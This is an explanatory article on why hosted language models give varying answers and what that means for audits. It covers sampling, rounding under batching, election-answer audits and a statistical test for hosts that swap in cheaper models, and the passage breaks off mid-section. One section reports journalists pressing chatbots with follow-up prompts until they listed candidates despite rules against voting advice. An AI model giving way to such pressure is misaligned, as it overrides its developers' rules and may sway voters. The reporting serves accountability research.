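# Why non-deterministic model serving makes AI providers harder to audit, compare and hold liable

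## Why the same request to a hosted model can get different answers

Non-deterministic serving means running an AI model for customers so that identical requests can get different answers. Nearly all commercial language models are served this way. Most people and firms use these models through a provider, a company that sells a model's answers over the internet. The provider may also be the developer, the company that trained the model, or it may only be a host that runs a model another company trained. Either way, the customer sends text to an endpoint (the network address at which one host serves one named model) and gets text back, but can't see how the request was processed.

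The variation is harmless and often welcome to someone drafting an email, but it becomes a problem when an outsider has to establish a fact about the service. An auditor may report that a chatbot gives wrong answers, a buyer may suspect that a cheap host runs a degraded copy of a model, and a claimant may want to show a court what a chatbot told her. Each of them can repeat the request and get a different answer, and the provider can attribute the difference to chance. Some of the variation is due to chance, but some comes from settings that the provider chose and never published, or from a change of model, and an outsider cannot tell these causes apart.

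### One token at a time

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Advanced usage* puts the average token at about three quarters of an English word, and customers pay by the token. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the computation on the longer text.

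Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with a vocabulary of four. A customer-service assistant has received a message about a refund, and its next token will be one of four actions: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. The model's scores for them are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The rule that turns scores into probabilities is

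probability of token *i* = exp(score of *i* / *T*) ÷ sum of exp(score / *T*) over all tokens

where *T* is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1 the four exponentials come to 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which add up to 19.125. Looking up the order therefore gets 12.182 ÷ 19.125, or 63.7%. A lower temperature piles more of the probability onto the leading token, and a higher one spreads it out:

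| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software treats that value as a special case and always picks the token with the highest score. At any other temperature, it gives each token a share of the range from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, then generates a random number in that range and picks the token whose share contains it. At temperature 1, looking up the order occupies the range from 0 to 0.637, and escalating occupies the range from 0.637 to 0.839. A draw of 0.70 therefore sends the customer's case to a human, even though escalation had only about a one in five chance.

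The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence, so sampling is unpredictable only if nobody has recorded the seed. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same weights, input text, software and seed will write the same answer token for token. A known seed can therefore help a tester check which model an endpoint runs.

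The argument holds only if the two copies also compute identical probabilities. A seed fixes the random draw but not the boundaries between the tokens, which depend on those probabilities. If the draw is 0.6368 and a tiny numerical difference shifts the first boundary from 0.6370 to 0.6367, the assistant escalates the case instead of looking up the order.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical requests to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. At a temperature of zero, which involves no random sampling, distinct outputs still appeared in roughly 24% of runs, and in about 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Deliberate sampling causes most of the variation that customers see, but not all of it.

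### A thousand requests at temperature zero

The clearest account of that remainder is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. They sent Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. Because they ran the model themselves, no undisclosed setting or unannounced version change could explain the outcome.

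The 1,000 responses included 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, where the text begins to name his birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, and a reader would hardly notice the difference. The 992 must have diverged repeatedly after that, since no complete answer appeared more than 78 times.

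The differences start with rounding, because a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. Thinking Machines explain the effect with a decimal format that keeps three significant digits. Suppose a computer using this format adds 1,230, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. The two totals differ only because the numbers were added in a different order.

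The formats used in practice are about as coarse. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which many language models run. The next number above 1 that bfloat16 can hold is about 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1, the result rounds back to 1, and if 0.0027 is then added, it rounds back to 1 again. If the two small numbers are added together first, their sum is 0.0043, which is just over half the distance to the next step, so adding it to 1 gives a result that rounds up to 1.0078.

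The order of addition depends on how many other requests the server is handling. A server collects waiting requests into a batch and computes them together, because a graphics chip (GPU) has many cores that would otherwise sit idle. Most of the work inside the model consists of long sums. With a large batch, there are enough sums for each core to add up a whole one from beginning to end. With a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits each sum into pieces, gives the pieces to several cores and then adds up their partial results. This changes the order of addition, as in the step from (1,230 + 4) + 4 to 1,230 + (4 + 4). The content of the other requests does not affect the answer, but their number changes from moment to moment with the load on the server, so the order of addition can change too.

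Usually the rounding doesn't change the text, because the most probable token is well ahead. But at temperature zero the software picks the most probable token however small its lead, so rounding can change the text when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same request, "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point, with 46.65% to 46.64% for "know".

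Once one token differs, the two answers diverge, because every later token depends on the text before it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM-42*. They ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one by one, then ran the same requests under a load of six per second, and compared the first 512 tokens of each answer. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. But after the first differing token, the next stretch of agreement was close to zero tokens long for most requests. A difference in one rounded digit can therefore produce two answers that look unrelated.

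Thinking Machines then replaced the routines that add numbers with "batch-invariant" versions, which add in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical, whereas before there had been 80 different ones. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers changed only these routines. The evidence comes from one prompt and one model, but nothing in the mechanism is specific to either. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has since made two other models batch-invariant, with 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal delay per token.

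### Why random timing is not the explanation

Until then, engineers mostly attributed the differences to the order in which parallel computations finish. A graphics chip runs thousands of small computations at once, and nobody can predict which will finish first. If the chip adds the results in the order they arrive, the rounding will vary at random. Yuan and colleagues also give this explanation, and Thinking Machines quotes a passage of theirs as an example of it, without naming them.

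This explanation is half right. Rounding does depend on order, and some GPU operations do add results as they arrive. But Thinking Machines point out that computing a language model's answer typically involves no such operation. When the same two large matrices are multiplied 1,000 times on a GPU, all 1,000 results agree to the last bit, even though the cores run in parallel. A server that received the same set of requests again would return the same answers. Answers vary because the server never does receive the same set, and no individual customer can see or choose what the others send. Servers that use CPUs or Google's TPUs have the same problem.

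The noise comes from routines chosen for speed, and the provider can choose others. The provider therefore can't fairly describe it as a property of the hardware that everybody has to live with, as it could if the cause were timing inside the chip. Nor does the provider have to change routines for every customer. Gond and colleagues designed their system to enforce repeatable answers only for the requests that need them, and they name auditing as one such use.

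### How far the scores move

The correction does not affect the results of Yuan and colleagues, because they changed the batch size and hardware on purpose. They ran four small open-weight models at temperature zero under twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. Results varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, its accuracy varied by 9.15 percentage points and the length of its answers by 9,189 tokens.

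These figures, often quoted as 9% and 9,000 tokens, are standard deviations across the twelve set-ups. People often quote them as if they were the difference between the best and worst results, but a standard deviation of that size in the accuracy score means the best and worst set-ups are at least 17 points apart.

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, though, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. The share of heads in 30 coin tosses would also vary by about nine points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points, even though more than 90% of the problems in that test got answers that diverged somewhere between set-ups. So the noise affects nearly every long answer but mostly cancels out in an average over many questions. The two models that do not reason at length were steadier on AIME'24, where their accuracy varied by less than two points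 and the length of their answers by about 100 to 200 tokens.

Higher precision nearly removes the effect. When Yuan and colleagues ran the model in 32-bit arithmetic, only 2.2% of the MATH500 problems got diverging answers, though memory use and running time doubled. Their models had seven or eight billion parameters, and they tested nothing above 70 billion, so it remains unclear how much answers vary in today's largest hosted models.

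### Four layers of variation

Customers of a hosted model can only assume that each request reaches the same model, set up in the same way. If it doesn't, sampling and rounding may not be the only causes of different answers. Variation can enter at four layers, and different parties control different layers.

| Layer | What the customer controls | What only the provider can see | Whether it can be removed |
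|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sampling | Temperature and seed, if the endpoint accepts them | Unpublished default settings | Yes, at temperature zero; a seed makes the draws repeatable |
| Numerical noise | Nothing | Batch sizes, chips and routines | Yes, but only by the provider |
| Serving configuration | The few settings on offer | Everything else | The provider can hold it fixed and publish it |
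| Model or version | The name in the request | Which weights computed the answer | The provider can keep a version fixed until it retires it |

Customers can no longer control deliberate sampling on several leading models. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the temperature setting and any request for token probabilities whenever the model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run without reasoning. Without those probabilities, customers also can't see which tokens were nearly tied. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* state that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any temperature other than the default, and that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, may do so too.

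Gateways, which pass requests on to many hosts, can drop or change an unsupported setting without returning an error that would alert the customer. The gateway OpenRouter states in its documentation that it ignores temperature settings for Claude Opus 4.7. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment that gave language models a graduate economics exam, set the temperature to zero on every call. OpenAI's reasoning models do not support the setting, but the calls succeeded through OpenRouter because the gateway silently adjusted them. A researcher who reports "temperature zero" in good faith may therefore be describing a setting that never took effect.

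Setting a seed does not guarantee identical answers either. OpenAI's documentation describes seeded answers as "(mostly) deterministic". Google Cloud promises only a best effort in *Content generation parameters*, and Microsoft tells customers that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the reported state of the system both match. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that the company has marked the seed as deprecated in its older interface and left it out of the newer one. A fixed seed still removes most of the difference between two sampled answers, though another user in the thread calls it pointless because the model's probabilities change from run to run. The seed cannot stop the numerical noise behind those changes, and customers cannot control that noise.

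Serving configuration is everything around the weights that affects the answer. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider adds to each request), limits on length, the routing of requests between machines, and the default sampling settings. It also includes quantization, or storing the model's numbers with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but somewhat less accurate. Little of this is public. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) warns programmers that default temperatures differ between providers and may change over time. For *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), researchers sent 200 requests to each of several commercial services on 1 September 2026 and recorded the default settings as unknown because the endpoints do not disclose them.

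The nearest thing to disclosure has been OpenAI's "system fingerprint", a code returned with the answer that changes when the company alters its set-up. In an older guide, OpenAI expected this to happen a few times a year. A customer can use the code to notice a change, but cannot tell from it whether OpenAI adopted a new routine for adding numbers or lowered the precision. The customer might accept the first change but object strongly to the second.

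There is even less evidence about the model itself. The customer names a model in the request, and the response includes a model name. In the lottery study, each service returned the same name in all 200 responses. For Mistral, this was "mistral-large-latest", the name used in the request, which does not identify the version running that day. The provider fills in the returned name, so it would be the same under model substitution, where the provider answers some or all requests with a model other than the one it named and billed.

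Providers change models without renaming them. Cohere, a Canadian developer, warns that "under-the-hood updates" may invalidate a seed. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, lists silent updates and batching among the reasons its results might not repeat, and its precautions show how much work this makes for an outsider. The researchers ran the methods they were comparing on the same day, requested a dated version wherever the provider offered one, and repeated the experiment with an open-weight model so that some results would not depend on a provider.

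A dated model version solves the problem only while the provider keeps it available. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026, and requests for either model through its API now fail. Researchers can apply to Anthropic for continued access, so anyone who wants to repeat an answer from one of those models through the API needs the consent of the company whose product they are examining.

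### Who needs what to be repeatable

Auditors, buyers and courts need different things. An auditor measures a rate, such as the share of questions that a chatbot gets wrong, and needs a second tester with the same questions and settings to get about the same rate. The wording of the answers can vary, but the model version and configuration must stay the same during the test. A buyer comparing hosts needs the difference between them to be repeatable. This requires the same open-weight model, settings and questions at every endpoint, and preferably a reference deployment, a copy that the buyer runs under known settings for comparison. A court often has to consider a single answer that one person received, which a rate can't establish. Someone who got one of the eight "New York City" answers in the Feynman experiment and then asked ten more times would have had a 92% chance of not seeing it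 again. The useful evidence for a court is the provider's output log, its stored record of requests and answers, or everything needed to replay the computation: the weights, the configuration, the seed and, unless the routines were batch-invariant, the batch.

Auditors and buyers have to decide how many questions to ask. Suppose a buyer knows from many runs that the reference deployment answers 80% of a certain kind of question correctly, and a host's endpoint gets 21 out of 30, or 70%. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values compatible with that score, runs from about 54% to 86%. That range includes 80%, so the host may be serving a worse copy, or it may be serving the same model, which scored low by chance.

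The buyer decides to accuse any host that answers 19 or fewer of the 30 questions correctly. An honest host with a true accuracy of 80% will score that low by chance in about 2.6% of tests, which is the rule's false-alarm rate. The rule's power is the chance of catching a host that has degraded the model. If the degraded copy has a true accuracy of 70%, the power is only about 27%, so roughly three in four such hosts would pass. With 300 questions and a cut-off of 226, the false-alarm rate stays about the same and the power rises to about 98%. The reference score also has to come from many runs. A buyer who measured it only once, on 30 questions, would be comparing two uncertain scores and would accuse honest hosts more often.

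Repeating each question also matters, and it matters more at higher temperatures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B refuses a given request, and compared the verdict from one run with that from five. The two agreed in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. If a provider neither accepts a temperature setting nor publishes its default, an auditor cannot tell where in this range the test falls and has to pay for extra runs to be safe.

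## An outside test of chatbots' voting answers, and how the companies replied

Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) put voters' questions to seven AI products and counted the wrong answers. The products were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google Search's AI Overviews and AI Mode. McQue (2026) reported the results for the broadcaster NPR the day before the vote in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, along with a smaller test by NPR itself. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Both tests were audits of behaviour, in which the testers judged the chatbots' answers without trying to establish which model had written them.

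### What the researchers asked and counted

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), a release by the nonprofit's founder, describes the work. The consultancy Dewey Digital sent the chatbots questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. The questions covered likely winners, candidates' policies and backgrounds, controversies and voting rules in 63 House, Senate and governors' races that forecasters had rated close. By 26 October the researchers had collected 151,872 answers.

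In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. For 5.9%, the error could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated in one voting answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If all seven products contributed equally to the sample, the other four must have averaged about 7%, so the overall 13.9% is a poor estimate for any single product. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones.

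Gardner does not say how many voting answers these rates are based on, how often the researchers repeated each question, or who scored the answers and by what standard. She promised the full methodology in a final report after the election. The overall total works out to about 2,400 answers per race, but it cannot replace these details because it covers every topic over several months, while the voting rates come from one month's sample of one topic.

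The error rate also depends on how the researchers counted refusals. For a set of questions that they asked in both languages, 32% of the Spanish voting answers were refusals, error messages or blank, compared with 14% of the English ones. If 14% of the whole October sample were such non-answers and the researchers included them in the total, the error rate among real answers would be 16.2% instead of 13.9%. Including non-answers would also let a provider improve its score by making its chatbot refuse more often.

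Other tests in 2026 produced higher rates, partly because they counted different things. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a Forum AI study that found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study that judged nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. An accurate but incomplete answer would fail that test but probably pass IFPG's.

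### The developer interface and the consumer app

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic spokesman Michael Aciman objected that IFPG did part of its research through an API, the interface developers use to build a model into their own software. He said some of Claude's safeguards may therefore not have been active. IFPG answered that it had separately checked Claude's API responses against its web responses and found them comparable.

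The objection is plausible because the same weights can be served in different configurations. On Claude.ai, the consumer app, Anthropic writes the system prompt, decides which tools the model has and can display notices around the answer. Developers who use the API write the system prompt and choose any tools themselves. Meta had earlier drawn the same distinction between developer and consumer use when it responded to a test of five models by election officials and researchers in early 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

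Web search is probably the tool that matters most here. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet* that a model's training ends well before polling day, so the model has to look up current information about a race. Without search, Claude might well give the deadline from an earlier election. In Anthropic's test of more than 600 election prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95%. If Claude had searched that often in IFPG's test, at most about 8% of its answers would have lacked a search, far fewer than the third that were wrong. Claude may have searched much less in IFPG's test, perhaps because the tool was off, which would support Anthropic's objection. Otherwise, it gave most of its wrong answers after searching, which would count heavily against the objection.

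IFPG's reply is hard to evaluate without the number of questions in its comparison. If the researchers asked 100 questions through each interface and Claude got 33 wrong each time, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference would extend about 13 percentage points either side of zero, so the web version's true error rate might be only 20%. Using the same questions for both interfaces would narrow the interval somewhat. With 1,000 questions per interface, it would extend about four points either side.

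Both parties could also be right. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a pop-up that Anthropic tried out as a safeguard in 2024, which sent Claude users with election questions to the voter-information site TurboVote. The pop-up is separate from the answer, so if the researchers compared only the text of the answers, they would have found the two interfaces alike even though voters on one of them also saw a link to a reliable source.

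The service was also changing during the test. On 15 October, Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026) reported that Claude would get state-specific voting details from the nonprofit Democracy Works. Tech Policy Press lists a similar arrangement between OpenAI and the same nonprofit. Aciman also told NPR that Anthropic had recently changed Claude.ai's default instructions for requests for voting advice. Gardner's own figures suggest wider changes. In October the platforms abruptly cut back on citing social media and began citing campaign websites more than all social platforms combined. A single error rate for October may therefore combine answers from two or more versions of the same product.

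### Who could settle the dispute

IFPG could settle most of the dispute by publishing its records. The researchers have their requests and the answers, and should know the interface, date and system prompt used for each, and whether search was on. With these records, anyone could calculate Claude's error rate for each interface and rescore the disputed answers. IFPG could also publish its internal comparison, including the number of questions.

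Only Anthropic knows which safeguards were active on which interface on each day of October, and only Anthropic has the Claude.ai output logs, which show what real voters received. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, in which 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting. That is up to about 1,275 conversations, enough to estimate an error rate to within about three percentage points if somebody checked the answers against state rules. A month after the NPR story, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) concluded from the company's own usage data that its safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources. Users' privacy is a good reason not to publish the conversations, but without them outsiders cannot check that conclusion.

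Microsoft did not contest Copilot's result and told NPR that it had improved how Copilot handles election questions. A new test could show whether Copilot is accurate now, but it could check whether one in four answers had been wrong in October only if Microsoft kept the old version and let somebody run it.

### What a hundred questions can show

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 100 different voting questions and gets 33 wrong answers. The usual approximation for the 95% confidence interval is

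measured rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of questions)

which here is 0.33 ± 1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 100), or 33% plus or minus about nine points. The true rate could lie anywhere from about 24% to 42%. Because the number of questions stands under a square root, the auditor needs four times as many to halve the interval.

With 100 questions each, an auditor could therefore say with some confidence that a chatbot with 10 wrong answers is better than one with 25. A gap between 25 and 33 wrong answers could easily be chance. IFPG's finding that ChatGPT did better than Claude is likely to hold up even if the October sample was modest, but its ranking of Copilot above Claude needs a larger sample, at least about 230 questions for each chatbot.

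These figures assume 100 different questions. An auditor who asks ten questions ten times each also ends up with 100 answers, but they contain less information, because a chatbot that gets a deadline wrong once will probably get it wrong again. Statisticians adjust for this with the formula

effective number of questions = answers ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *m* is the number of repeats and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same question. If the repeats were unrelated, *r* would be 0 and the 100 answers would count in full. If each question always came out right or always came out wrong, *r* would be 1 and they would count as ten, with an interval of roughly 4% to 63% around a rate of one in three. At a correlation of 0.5 they count as about 18.

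Different questions can overlap in the same way. States set the rules for voting, so questions about registration deadlines in two Michigan districts are effectively the same question. Asking about the deadline in each of IFPG's 63 races therefore can't provide 63 independent tests of whether a chatbot knows it.

Repeating a question also shows the auditor what kind of error they have found. A chatbot with an error rate of one in three might get the same third of the questions wrong every time, or it might get every question wrong a third of the time. In the first case, a voter who asks again gets the same wrong deadline and has no reason to doubt it. In the second, a voter who asks twice gets one right and one wrong answer in four cases out of nine, and can at least see that something is off. The remedies also differ, because a consistent error suggests a bad source or outdated training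 data, whereas an intermittent one may depend on whether the model searched.

### Failures too rare to see

In NPR's own test, according to Bot Mutiny, journalists posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, including one saying the voter was "in a hurry", ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. Gemini declined all three voters. OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, took the opposite view of rules against giving such advice, saying "it has to work every time".

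No test can establish that a rule works every time. If a chatbot breaks a rule with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 runs, that is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%. An auditor who sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. When there are many runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately the same limit. If Gemini's record consists of three independent conversations without a failure, the full formula gives a limit of about 63%.

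An auditor needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 failure at least once, because the chance of missing it in every run is 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5%. With 300 runs, the chance of seeing it is only 26%. Such a rare failure still matters because if a million people ask, about a thousand of them would encounter it. The runs also have to resemble the prompts those people use, since an auditor who repeats one prompt 3,000 times learns very little about the others.

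Scoring this many answers is now harder than collecting them. IFPG collected about 21,700 per product, assuming its total was split evenly among the products. But someone has to read each answer and decide whether it breaks the rule, and when failures are rare, a few wrongly flagged answers can outnumber the real failures. If 3,000 runs contain three real failures, a scorer who catches all three but wrongly flags one good answer in 200 would report about 18 failures.

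### A test that measured ordinary variation

Princeton researchers tested whether ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations slants its answers about elections. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in five states, who asked the same election questions from their own accounts between 31 October and 3 November. To account for variation between runs, each participant asked the questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being told whether memory had been on.

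The second run with memory off makes the result convincing. Any two answers will differ a little in slant, so a tester who compared one answer with memory and one without would find a difference even if memory had no effect. The Princeton researchers measured how much two memory-off answers typically differ, and found that answers with and without memory differ by 0.12 standard deviations more, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Chance alone would produce so large a gap less than once in a thousand tries. On average, memory moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. This result is weaker statistically, and both effects are small. But the comparison separates the effect of a feature that OpenAI chose to build from the variation that sampling and rounding would cause anyway.

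The design also avoids Anthropic's objection to IFPG, since the answers came from the consumer product under real accounts. But nobody else can repeat the test exactly, because the answers depend on 160 private conversation histories. The test concerns slant, so it neither supports nor contradicts IFPG's error rates. On voting advice, the Algorithms+Elections Project found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers, or 0.35%. The confidence interval is about 0.04% to 1.25%, or wider if answers to the same person resemble each other. That rate applies to voters who ask a set question, not to those who insist, as NPR did when it obtained a list of candidates from ChatGPT within a few prompts.

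An easier method is to test under a few typical conditions and report them. For *AI and Elections*, the States United Democracy Center used a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in an incognito window, and Google's AI under an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. It found that, across nearly 1,000 answers from two rounds, the products directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Another group could recreate these three conditions, unlike the private histories or an unspecified mixture of API and web requests.

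### What the companies' own auditors would have to record

Reuters reported on 3 December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Microsoft and Perplexity, which make two of the seven products IFPG tested, are not among them. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to decide what to record.

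An auditor with a contract could obtain records that IFPG had no means of getting. Lack of access has held back outsiders before. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, a study of the 2024 state elections in Germany, helped to improve Copilot's safeguards in German, but barriers to data access greatly restricted the researchers' work on other chatbots. For a second auditor to get about the same rate, the first would need to keep at least the following:

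| What to record | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Every prompt in its exact wording and language, with any follow-ups | Auditor |
| Interface, type of account, location, and whether memory was on | Auditor |
| Date and time of each request, and the model name returned | Auditor |
| Exact model version, system prompt, sampling settings and active safeguards | Provider |
| Searches the model made and the pages it read | Provider, except for the pages it cites |
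| Every change to the service during the test | Provider |
| All answers, including refusals, with the scoring rules and the correct answers | Auditor |
| Number of different questions, and repeats of each | Auditor |

The date of a test matters even when the provider changes nothing, because the news changes. Fortune (2025) reported on a study of 16 million election answers, in which the traits that models associated with candidates shifted over time, possibly in response to events. When a model searches the web, a second auditor who asks a week later may be testing it on different pages, so the first auditor needs to save copies of the pages. If an AI judge scores the answers, as in the Princeton study, the auditor should also record the judge's version and settings, since it is a hosted model that its provider can change.

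The provider would also have to keep the tested version and configuration available until a second auditor had finished with them. Some of the requests should come from ordinary accounts that the provider doesn't know about. Otherwise it could give the auditor's account a better configuration or model than its customers get, and the auditor would have to detect the switch from the answers alone.

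## Checking whether an endpoint runs the model it names

A host can save money by substituting a cheaper model on only some requests. A single answer doesn't reveal the switch, because the cheaper model usually writes something reasonable too. In October 2026, Mei, Tian and colleagues at the company TokenRhythm published *API-TAIL*, which describes a test for such partial substitution based on the text of a few hundred answers. They tried it on hosts of two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, reached through the gateway OpenRouter. The test needs no seed or token probabilities from the host, and it works even if the host ignores the requested temperature. However, the auditor needs the claimed model's weights to run a copy of it.

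### Honest hosts differ from one another

The simplest check is to send the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference deployment and compare the answers. An auditor who uses a single reference deployment for every host can mistake a difference in settings for a different model, because honest hosts use different serving configurations and seldom publish them. These configurations can include the temperature, the system prompt, a cut-off for unlikely tokens, and a penalty that lowers the score of any token already in the answer.

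A test can flag even the developer's own endpoint if it doesn't allow for the settings that endpoint uses. In an earlier study, Mei and colleagues found that the developer of Qwen3.8-27B applies a penalty of about 1.5 to tokens that have already appeared. When they later left penalties out of the settings they counted as legitimate, their test flagged the developer's endpoint in 26.9% of audits of short answers.

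The auditor therefore has to list honest configurations and flag an endpoint only if its answers fit none of them. Statisticians call this testing a composite null hypothesis. The API-TAIL list has 16 to 19 entries for each combination of model and answer length. These entries cover different temperatures, cut-offs and penalties, a default system prompt, and copies of the model with weights stored in eight or four bits.

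Each setting on the list protects some honest hosts, but it also gives dishonest ones another way to avoid detection, because a cheaper model's answers may resemble those the claimed model gives under that setting. The list also determines what hosts may do without telling anyone. By including four-bit weights, the researchers chose not to treat quantization as cheating, and a buyer who paid for full precision may well disagree.

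### How the test scores an answer

The auditor feeds each returned answer to a local copy of the claimed model, which computes how probable each token was at its position. The surprisal of a token is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. In the earlier example of the refund assistant at temperature 1, looking up the order had a probability of 63.7% and a surprisal of 0.45, while denying the refund had a probability of 1.9% and a surprisal of 3.95. If the claimed model chose the actions, their surprisal would average 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.75, so a denial is about 3 above the average.

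For a whole answer, the auditor adds up these differences and divides by the standard deviation of the total:

score = sum of (surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ √(sum of the variances)

Suppose an answer consists of 30 tokens, each a choice among the same four actions. The surprisal of one choice has a variance of 0.56, so the standard deviation of the total is √(30 × 0.56), or 4.1. An answer with five denials and otherwise typical choices exceeds the expected surprisal by 13.5, which gives it a score of 13.5 / 4.1, or 3.3. The claimed model would produce an answer with five or more denials about once in 4,000 attempts.

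The auditor doesn't know which temperature the host used. If it was lower than the auditor assumes, all the answers will look less surprising than they should, and if it was higher, more surprising. So the auditor tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero. Fitting a single temperature to all 200 answers corrects for a setting that shifted them together, without making a few odd answers look normal. It does help a cheating host slightly, because substitution can raise the fitted temperature, which makes unlikely tokens look less surprising. With 10% of the requests substituted, the fitted temperature for Qwen's short answers rose from an average of 0.498 to 0.567.

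Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues generated answers from the claimed model under every configuration on their list and simulated 2,000 honest audits for each. For each configuration, they found the count that 95% of the audits did not exceed, then used the largest of these counts as the threshold. The thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 answers in 200.

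### Twenty substituted answers among 200

Suppose a host answers 20 of an auditor's 200 requests with a cheaper model. If honest scores were exactly normally distributed, 0.135% of them would exceed 3, or about 0.3 answers in a fully honest batch of 200. An auditor who had to allow only for that case could flag any endpoint with two or more such answers, and would accuse an honest host in about 3% of audits. But the threshold for Qwen's short answers is 7, so the auditor has to see at least eight before flagging the endpoint. The threshold is higher partly because real scores are not exactly normal and partly to allow for other configurations.

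The allowance matters little if the cheaper model writes very differently from the claimed one, but it matters a great deal if the two are similar:

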